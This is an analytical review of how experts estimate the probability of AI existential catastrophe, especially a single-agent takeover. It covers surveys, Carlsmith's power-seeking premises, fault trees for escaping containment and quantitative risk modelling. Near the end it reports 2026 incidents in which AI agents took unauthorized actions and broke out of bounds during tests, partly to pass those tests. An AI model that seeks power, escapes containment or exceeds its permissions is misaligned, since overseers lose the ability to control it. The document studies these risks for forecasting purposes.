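The main defence of the study is that it was meant to explore possible futures, not to produce probabilities. Kilian and colleagues present it as a way to help governments and institutions prepare for surprises. The survey's author was more explicit in his replies to the sceptical reader, who expected the survey to collect "vague intuitive guesses". He said the scores would sort conditions into broad categories, such as unlikely but high in impact, rather than show that fast takeoff was 80 percent likely. The stories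 would then show planners combinations they might not have considered.

This is a good defence of the four futures, but not of the claims about what experts believe. A planner who reads about *Shadow Intelligent Networks* can ask who would notice a dangerous network of individually weak systems, and that question is useful whether the likelihood is 0.3 or 0.7. But when Kilian and colleagues write that conditions scored "at or below 50 percent probability" and that belief in a solitary developer has declined, they are reporting experts' opinions about what will happen, and readers can fairly expect the numbers to support those claims.

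The survey's author came to a similar view of the questions and wrote that he would not ask about likelihood in any future version, because the word made people think of probabilities, which would require more precise questions. He also hoped to hold a workshop where experts would judge how one condition in each pair might affect the other. For instance, they could be asked how likely centralized diffusion would be after a fast takeoff, which can't be worked out by averaging or multiplying the separate ratings.

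## Asking experts for a total risk and for each scenario's share

Separate ratings of takeoff, diffusion and capability cannot show how likely the three are to occur together. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about whole futures, and they have mostly done so with two kinds of question. One is about the *total*, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by any route. The other is about a *share*, the conditional probability that a particular scenario was responsible, given that AI caused such a catastrophe.

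Multiplying the two gives the probability of an existential catastrophe through that scenario:

probability of the scenario = total × share

An expert who puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and the single-agent share at 30 percent should therefore give the single-agent scenario a probability of 3 percent. Another expert might choose the same share but put the total risk at 0.1 percent. That expert should give the scenario 0.03 percent, a hundred times less, so readers can't tell how likely an expert thinks the scenario is from the share alone.

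Shares let people who disagree about the total risk compare their views of what would go wrong. But they are awkward for sceptics, who have to imagine an outcome they consider nearly impossible and then estimate how likely each scenario is to have caused it.

### The 2020 survey of shares

The most direct evidence on the single agent's share comes from Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent an online survey to 135 researchers, mostly at leading organizations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave a probability to each of five scenarios, plus "other scenarios":

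- **Superintelligence:** one AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and little that people value survives.
- **Influence-seeking systems:** one of the two failures in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, ending with people extinct or without any influence over the future.
- **Easily measured goals:** Christiano's other failure, in which people permanently lose some of their influence. This excludes futures in which either of the first two scenarios also occurs.
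- **War:** people fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI.
- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The first is the single-agent scenario. Clarke and colleagues named it after Bostrom's book, but later thought this was probably a mistake because the book describes many scenarios.

The median share was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". For the single-agent scenario, a quarter of respondents gave 5 percent or less and a quarter gave 20 percent or more. Few respondents thought all five scenarios were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. About 64 percent gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less each, and at least one respondent per scenario gave it 70 percent or more.

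To gauge this disagreement, Clarke and colleagues consider a case in which respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. Answers for any one scenario would then be about 28 percentage points from the mean on average. For the single-agent scenario, the actual average distance was 13 points, nearly half that. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die), even though they were instructed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

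Medians are a poor way to divide up a whole because they need not add up to it. The six medians here add up to somewhere between 70 and 82.5 percent, although each respondent was dividing up 100 percent. The medians for the three scenarios with misaligned AI add up to at most 37.5 percent, yet the median respondent gave those scenarios a combined 50 percent. The mean shares were higher, at 15 to 18 percent for each named scenario and 25 percent for "other", because a few very high answers pull up a mean but not a median. Which measure to use depends on whether the reader wants the group's average opinion (the mean) or a typical member's opinion (the median).

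The single agent's share also depends on how the survey defined that scenario. An agent that spent years gaining the trust of governments, as in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, would not fit the survey's word "quickly", so respondents who expected something similar may have chosen "other". Some respondents may also have counted many cooperating copies as one system, and others as several. The figure of 10 to 12.5 percent is therefore probably a little low for the broader scenario, which doesn't require speed.

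Each scenario's share also depends on which alternatives the survey lists. "Other" had the largest median share, and most of the futures that respondents described under it had no public write-up. Critch published the production web scenario the following year. If a new survey listed it separately, some respondents might lower the single-agent scenario's share to make room for it, even if they had learned nothing new about either.

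One reader of the survey tried to turn the shares into funding priorities, and calculated that work on cooperation was only half as important as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were so uncertain and the scenarios overlapped. Clarke also objected that better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely, which would be a problem for the calculation even if the shares were exact.

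### Why most respondents had lowered their estimate

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single-agent scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to think that other scenarios would happen first, and could still find a fast takeoff as plausible as before. Clarke and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that respondents found Bostrom's argument less convincing.

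Suppose a researcher who joined the field in 2014 knew only one detailed story about AI catastrophe, the single-agent scenario, and gave it a probability of 8 percent out of a total risk of 10 percent. By 2020 she has read about influence-seeking systems and AI-driven wars, and her total has risen to 20 percent. The single-agent scenario still has a probability of 8 percent, but its share of the total has fallen from 80 to 40 percent. If she also decides that another catastrophe would come first in a quarter of her single-agent futures, the scenario's probability falls to 6 percent and its share to 30 percent, even though she has not changed her mind about any premise of Bostrom's argument.

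The timing supports this explanation, since almost all the alternatives became prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. But Christiano and Drexler also published objections to the older picture in those years, and some respondents surely found them convincing. The survey results don't distinguish the two groups. The survey also relied on respondents' memories of their earlier views, which are less reliable than answers recorded at the time.

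### Totals from AI researchers

The best-known estimates of total risk come from a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 of them, collected in October 2023. Everyone received a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random to test how much the wording mattered.

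The same research project repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, gives the main numbers.

| Survey and outcome | Median probability | Respondents who gave at least 10 percent |
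|---|---|---|
| 2023: the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
| 2023: advances in AI cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| 2023: people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| 2024: advances in AI cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 10% | 51%, with three versions of the question combined |

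The second and third rows look contradictory. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily made this mistake. The shares who answered 10 percent or more, 47 and 51 percent, are also close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Such a small difference can double the median because most people answer these questions in round numbers, so the median moves from 5 to 10 percent as soon as half the group answers 10 percent or more.

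The same thing explains most of the apparent doubling of the median risk between 2023 and 2024. Across the three extinction questions combined, about 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent in 2023, compared with 51 percent in 2024. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median exaggerates how much.

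The form of the question had a clearer effect. The mean answer to the first question in the table was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the general question about extinction, even though the first question assumes that very advanced AI will exist, which should make a catastrophe more likely. The most likely reason is that the first question, unlike the general one, required respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so a higher probability for extinction meant a lower one for other outcomes. Everyone answered the five-outcome question and one of the others, so some people must have given quite different probabilities for nearly the same event in the same survey.

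The experts' answers also vary widely around the averages. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers to the general question from 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent. In the 2024 survey, 26 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 25 percent.

Neither survey divided the total between one agent and many. The closest comparison in Grace and colleagues' survey is between two scenarios from a separate list of eleven. In one, developers set a powerful AI system's goals wrongly and it causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 46 percent of respondents thought one of these deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43 percent thought so about the other. This is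 weak evidence about the number of agents, because the scenarios also differ in how bad the outcome is. Grace and colleagues also point out that people can be concerned about a scenario because they think it is likely or because they think it would be disastrous.

The 2024 figures were already out of date when they were published, because respondents had not seen the agents of 2026. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues the researchers sampled. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied. A newer survey suggests greater worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, 34 percent had said that slower progress would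 make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

### How the answer depends on who gives it

People who work on AI risk give higher totals. In February 2026, before a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. The question was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, so these figures are not strictly totals for AI. One respondent attributed most of the extinction risk to events such as nuclear war. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, while another considered permanent disempowerment a significant risk but put extinction below 10 percent.

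The high figures partly reflect selection, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The leaders could still be right. They may have chosen the work because they understood the arguments better than others, or because they were unusually easy to persuade, and a survey cannot show which.

National-security specialists appear to be less worried than AI researchers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security*, 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to a catastrophe in which AI causes at least 10 million deaths. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A catastrophe that kills 10 million people should be more likely than extinction, so if the two groups had similar views, the specialists' percentage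 would have been the higher one.

By contrast, Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with half of such researchers giving extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10 percent, because a person can think the risk is one in ten and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

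The 3 percent figure therefore measures priorities. A sceptic can still reasonably infer from it that many respondents may never have thought about the probability of extinction until they had to give a number in a survey. Such respondents might well choose 5 or 10 percent because it sounds suitably small. The preference for round numbers fits this suspicion, although careful forecasters also round.

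*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined how much AI experts know about the arguments about existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. One of the ideas covered was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. Only 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract misreports the 21 percent as the proportion who had heard of it.)

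Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study, and they are likely both to know the terms and to worry.

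Two of his other results count against the explanation. First, respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage, which for most of them was a warning about advanced technology. A few pages may not be enough to change anyone's mind, but if missing information were the problem, the passage should have had more effect. Second, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many people accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

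Safety researchers have usually thought about the single-agent scenario in detail, but many of them entered the field because they found such scenarios convincing. Other AI researchers are less likely to have chosen their field because of such concerns, but a large proportion of them have not studied the arguments. It is better to survey both groups and report their answers separately, because a combined average would depend mainly on how many people from each group replied.

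Language models are not a substitute for either group. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models the general question from the 2023 survey, and their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than that of the human answers. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models probably agree in part because their training data includes published human estimates.

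The study also does not divide the risk between one agent and many. Kauk had each model choose the most likely main cause from malicious use, competition, organizational failures and "rogue AI", and 88 percent of the answers were rogue AI. That category covers any number of highly intelligent agents that people cannot control. The 88 percent also does not measure rogue AI's share of the risk, because a model that assigned 40 percent of the risk to rogue AI and 20 percent to each of the other causes would still have to choose rogue AI.

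### Turning shares into probabilities

The available totals and shares come from different people, but multiplying them gives a rough idea of the risk from a single agent. For the single agent's share, the table uses the lower and upper quartiles from the 2020 survey, 5 and 20 percent, and a value near the median. A total risk of 5 percent is the 2023 median for the general question, and a total risk of 20 percent is slightly above the 2024 mean.

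| Total risk from AI | Share of 5% | Share of 10% | Share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The single-agent scenario has a probability of 0.25 to 1 percent if the total risk is 5 percent, and 1 to 4 percent if the total is 20 percent. The total and the share matter equally here because each varies by a factor of four, making the highest result sixteen times the lowest.

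These figures are only illustrative. Multiplying a total by a share is valid when one person holds both beliefs, and nobody in either survey is known to have held both of the numbers in any cell. The safety researchers who gave the shares would probably have given totals well above 5 percent. The AI researchers who gave the totals might have chosen quite different shares, especially if they had never considered why an AI system would seek power.

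Even when the same people answer both questions, multiplying the medians can give the wrong result. For example, three experts might give totals of 2, 10 and 50 percent and single-agent shares of 10, 1 and 40 percent. The median total and the median share are both 10 percent, so multiplying them gives 1 percent. But the experts' own probabilities for the scenario are 0.2, 0.1 and 20 percent, with a median of 0.2 percent. Multiplying the medians overstates that figure by a factor of five and also hides one expert's estimate of 20 percent.

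The total and the share must also cover the same catastrophes. The 2020 shares cover every existential catastrophe from AI, including wars and deliberate misuse. The 2023 question about people's inability to control AI leaves out most of those cases, so the single agent should have a larger share of what remains. If it has 10 of the 50 percentage points that the median respondent gave to misaligned AI, its share of loss of control is 20 percent. The median answer to the 2023 question was 10 percent, so the single agent's probability would be 2 percent. Using its original share of 10 percent would give 1 percent.

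The table also doesn't show the full range of expert opinion. By definition, about half the respondents gave shares at or outside the quartiles. Someone who gave the single agent a share of 70 percent, as at least one respondent did, and put the total risk at 20 percent would give the scenario a probability of 14 percent. Someone who put the total risk at 0.1 percent would give it less than 0.1 percent, whatever its share.

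A new survey could avoid most of these problems by asking each expert for both numbers, with one definition of catastrophe, one deadline and a rule for futures that fit more than one scenario. The researchers should multiply each person's answers before calculating a median, and publish the spread of the results. They could also ask directly, on a different page, for the probability of the single-agent scenario. If an expert gives a total of 10 percent and a share of 20 percent, her answers imply a probability of 2 percent. If she then puts the scenario at 5 percent, her answers are inconsistent, and the researchers can ask her which of the three numbers she wants to change.

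## Multiplying the probabilities of the steps

An expert who cannot put a number on a whole future may find it easier to estimate one step at a time. The first estimate is the probability of the first step. The second assumes that the first step has happened, the third assumes that the first two have, and so on. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that every step happens. For three steps, A, B and C:

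P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Unlike multiplying separate ratings, this works whether or not the steps affect one another.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the risk from AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. These systems are "capable planners" in the table, which traces 1,000 equally likely futures through Carlsmith's six premises. Each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

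| By 2070: | Probability | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable planners | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
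| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is about 5 percent. The figures for the later premises are easy to misread because they are conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that power-seeking AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage if the first three premises were true, so the overall chance of that damage was 13.5 percent.

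His lowest figures are for premises 3 and 5. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many that behaved badly. As for premise 5, a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might respond to such a disaster with recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban. However, a world that had let the problem grow so large might not be able to stop it.

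In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Small increases could produce such a change, since adding seven percentage points to each premise, capped at 100 percent, brings the total to about 10 percent.

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every premise gives a result of about 13 percent, and subtracting ten gives about 1.6 percent, roughly an eightfold difference. Yet few people could say with confidence whether a premise about the 2060s deserves 40 percent or 50. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

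A ten-point change in a premise's probability has the largest proportional effect on the product when the starting probability is low. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 50 percent increases the product by a quarter, while raising premise 2 from 80 to 90 percent increases it by an eighth. An expert with limited time should therefore spend more of it on premises 3 and 5 than on the others.

### How far other people's answers differed

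Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where Carlsmith worked, invited others to review his draft, and twelve of them made their own estimates public. Half put the overall probability at 2 percent or less. Kokotajlo gave 65 percent and Soares more than 77 percent, while the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 percent, or about one chance in five million.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, about the same premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). In the table, the reviewers' range leaves out Soares, who grouped several premises together, and an anonymous reviewer whose answers were partly ambiguous.

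| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

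Thorstad gave the extremely low estimates for premises 3 and 5. The other reviewers ranged from 15 to 80 percent on premise 3 and from 20 to 95 percent on premise 5, and their largest relative differences were over feasibility and trillion-dollar failures.

Modest disagreements can multiply into a very large one. Kokotajlo and another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, differed by at most a factor of five on each premise. But Kokotajlo's figure was higher on all six, so the product of his answers is about a hundred times Garfinkel's.

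The superforecasters thought people would probably build dangerous systems but would probably also stop them. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's figure, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his.

Part of the gap concerns values rather than forecasts. Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a philosophical question, because someone might think AI systems would create a good future without people in charge. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.5 percent chance of disempowerment, about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. With it, their result is about a twenty-fifth of his.

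The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median estimate of the overall probability was 1 percent. These figures can differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Their answers to two other questions are harder to reconcile. They gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, but an 80 percent chance that capable planners would be feasible by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, since a capable planner doesn't have to be good at everything, but he isn't sure that this justifies such a large gap.

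He lowered his own estimate only a little after seeing the results. Few of the written arguments persuaded him, and he questioned how much a good record on short-term questions should count for forecasts about 2070.

### From any number of agents to one

None of the six premises requires a single agent. Premise 5 is about the combined effect of power-seeking, so thousands of unconnected systems could satisfy it. Carlsmith says he was less concerned than some other writers with one actor dominating the world. Estimating the probability of a single-agent scenario therefore requires one more factor, the probability that the scenario involves a single agent if all six premises are true.

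The medians in the survey by Clarke and colleagues suggest a share of about a fifth. A fifth of Carlsmith's original 5 percent is 1 percent, and a fifth of his revised figure is more than 2 percent.

The extra factor has to be estimated from the futures in which humanity has already lost. As an invented example, suppose that one system is far ahead of all others in 35 of the 135 futures with trillion-dollar failures (premise 4), and that it disempowers humanity in 28 of those 35. In the other 100, many systems have similar abilities, and they disempower humanity in 26. The total is 54, as in Carlsmith's chain. One system was far ahead in 26 percent of the 135 futures, but in 52 percent of the 54 in which humanity lost. Multiplying by 26 percent would give the single-agent scenario a probability of 1.3 percent, while the correct answer is 2.7 percent.

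The chain also leaves out some single-agent scenarios. For example, a system might escape during testing, before its developers found it attractive enough to deploy. An expert who thinks this is likely must estimate its probability separately and add it to the result.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

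One surprising result doesn't refute a 2 percent forecast, because events with that probability should happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence of a mistake. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver probably judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump pass the earlier ones.

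For example, suppose that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance in a careless world and a 30 percent chance in a careful one. An expert who considers each step separately will give it 60 percent, and multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. But each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next step more likely. If each step is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, the correct figures are 60 percent for the first, 75 for the second, 84 for the third and nearly 90 for the last. Multiplying all six gives about 27 percent.

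People may also avoid high probabilities because they sound overconfident. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 90 percent, the product is 53 percent. An expert who cautiously gives each step 80 percent will get 26 percent, and splitting the same scenario into more steps would make the error larger. Yudkowsky concludes that the approach is "a doomed methodology".

Chains also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might still seek power. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Kokotajlo seems to have allowed more for them, since his answers to the six premises multiply to about 44 percent, 21 points below the total he gave.

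Soares objected to the direction of Carlsmith's argument, which lists things that must go wrong before humanity loses control. Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith tried rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six, and also in terms of what would keep people safe, and still got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, as he says himself, because he already knew the longer version's result.

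In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's main reply is that refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. An AI takeover can sound like one event even if it requires a feasible technology, a failure of testing, a slow response by governments and a route to physical power. Someone who estimates the probability of the whole story at once may not notice that each of these is uncertain.

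Adding up routes can go wrong too. A forum user, TFD, points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes produces a total that is far too high. If ten separate routes to catastrophe each have a 1 percent probability and an expert gives each 3 percent, the total comes to 30 percent instead of 10. People seldom do this calculation openly. They are more likely to say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

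The objection is a good reason to distrust the product of a long chain, but not to stop using chains. Someone who gives only a total, such as 30 percent, still faces the problem of conditional probability, and nobody else can see where the number came from. The superforecasters' survey sensibly included a question about whether their direct estimate differed from the product, and in which direction. An expert who finds a large difference can look for the premise responsible by imagining a news report that all the earlier steps have just happened.

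### Fault trees

Engineers use a diagram called a *fault tree* to combine necessary steps with alternative routes. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, while an OR gate means that one is enough. If two causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, the calculations are:

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

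With two causes of 50 percent each, an AND gate gives 25 percent and an OR gate gives 75 percent.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that improves itself and takes control. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

1. Such a superintelligence is possible.
2. People build the first self-improving system.
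3. Efforts to contain it fail.
4. Human efforts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

This list differs from the conditions of the single-agent scenario, partly because it allows for more than one superintelligence.

The tree branches into alternatives below these conditions. The first self-improving system could be a general intelligence, a specialist in AI research or a design that partly imitates the brain. It could also be a complete copy of a human brain, but that route has its own AND gate because researchers would have to scan the brain, convert the scan into a digital model and run it. The system could lack safe goals because nobody tried to provide them, the theory was wrong, the programmers made a mistake or an adversary interfered. Most branches also include a box for "other" causes as a reminder that the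 list is probably incomplete.

The tree diagram can show where an intervention would help. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards reviewing risky research might have more effect on large projects to imitate the brain than on intelligence emerging from existing networks. Safety research could affect thirty points in the tree where efforts to give an AI safe goals might fail.

They did not assign any probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain without much more research. The choice of gate needs care even without numbers. In one sentence they say that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next they say that the system must both improve itself *and* escape containment. The second version makes more sense, because a system that never becomes superintelligent cannot take control as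 a superintelligence. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50 percent probability, using an "or" gate instead of an "and" gate would triple the calculated risk of losing containment, from 25 to 75 percent.

A fault tree can include the routes that a chain of steps omits, but the difficulty with conditional probabilities remains, because many of the failures in the tree would have a common cause. For example, a company in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, so multiplying the probabilities of those two failures as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

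### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Premise 1 has gained the most support since Carlsmith wrote. OpenAI's estimates of its own agents' success on longer research assignments more than doubled during 2026. METR's time horizons, the length of tasks (in human working time) that agents complete half the time, also grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026. Neither measure tests whether an agent understands its own position. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this as a separate claim, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

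Carlsmith doubted premise 2 mainly because collections of specialized tools might do most of the work, as in Drexler's model. The demand for commercial agents weakens that doubt, although a company may still prefer agents with limited goals and little understanding of power.

Even if this evidence made premise 1 certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original 5 percent would rise only to 7.9 percent. If premise 2 were certain as well, it would rise to 9.9 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether systems will seek power and whether people can stop them. But the other figures might also change. Carlsmith thought fifty years was a long time to make progress on alignment, so an expert who now expects capable planners much sooner may want to raise the probability of premise 3.

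Two people with the same total estimate may revise it very differently in response to the same news. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both reviewed Carlsmith's draft and gave a total of about 2 percent. Wallace gave premise 1, that capable planners would be feasible by 2070, only a 10 percent chance. The engineer gave it 90 percent but thought trillion-dollar failures unlikely. If both became certain of premise 1 and kept their other answers, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 percent and the engineer's to only 2.5 percent.

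The evidence on premise 3 is more mixed. Besides the Hugging Face incident, the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorized actions by agents during tests in 2026. Such cases make it harder to believe that developers can easily keep capable agents within bounds. They are weaker evidence of lasting power-seeking, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack seem mainly to have been trying to pass their test.

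Philosophers still dispute the theory behind this premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. Showing that some extra resources would be useful to an agent, for instance, is not enough, because the argument requires agents that would go as far as disempowering humanity. Thorstad's criticism is a good reason not to treat premise 3 as nearly certain, but it does not by itself justify the 0.1 percent probability he gave it as a reviewer, because a claim can be true even if no one has argued for it convincingly.

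Unauthorized actions could even lower the probability of premise 4, because Carlsmith expected smaller failures to act as warnings, and no known incident has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. If developers and governments respond well, the incidents of 2026 will have made a larger failure less likely, but if agents keep breaking out despite repeated attempts to stop them, the same incidents will look like early steps toward one. Experts should therefore pay as much attention to what people changed after the incidents as to how many there were.

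There is little direct evidence on premise 5, because no group of AI systems has tried to disempower humanity. The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated on a large scale, which Carlsmith had listed as a possible advantage of AI systems over people. But overcoming governments and armies would be far harder than attacking one company. Premise 6 depends mainly on what makes a future good, which incident reports cannot settle.

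### What current risk models can do

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed method, tested mainly on cyberattacks. Researchers choose representative scenarios, divide each into measurable parts and estimate the harm without AI. They then select evidence such as test scores, ask experts how much AI with a given score would change each part, and combine the answers. The basic calculation multiplies the frequency of attempted attacks, their probability of success and the damage they do.

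Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8 percent, the expected damage rises to $32 million.

Experts using the method give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then draws a random value from every range, calculates the damage and repeats this many times, a procedure called *Monte Carlo simulation*. This produces a spread of possible losses, which an analyst can use to estimate, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Murray and colleagues collect the experts' estimates through a modified Delphi study. They are also exploring whether language models could stand in for scarce experts once researchers have checked the models' answers against human ones.

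Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but it fits a single takeover badly. Nobody can count how many AI systems attempt one each year, and the risk without AI is zero by definition, so there is no baseline to adjust. Even for ordinary harms, they say that data on damage caused by AI are too scarce to test the models properly. An estimate of the single-agent scenario is harder still to test, because it can't be compared with a series of later results, as an estimate that AI will multiply cyber losses by ten could be.

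*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify what is missing from AI risk modelling. Engineers developed fault trees and similar methods for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose ways of failing they could largely list in advance. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, makes decisions that are hard to interpret and can produce errors that look like correct answers. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is. They list open questions about the structure and scope of models, the use of evidence, testing, and who should keep the models up to date.

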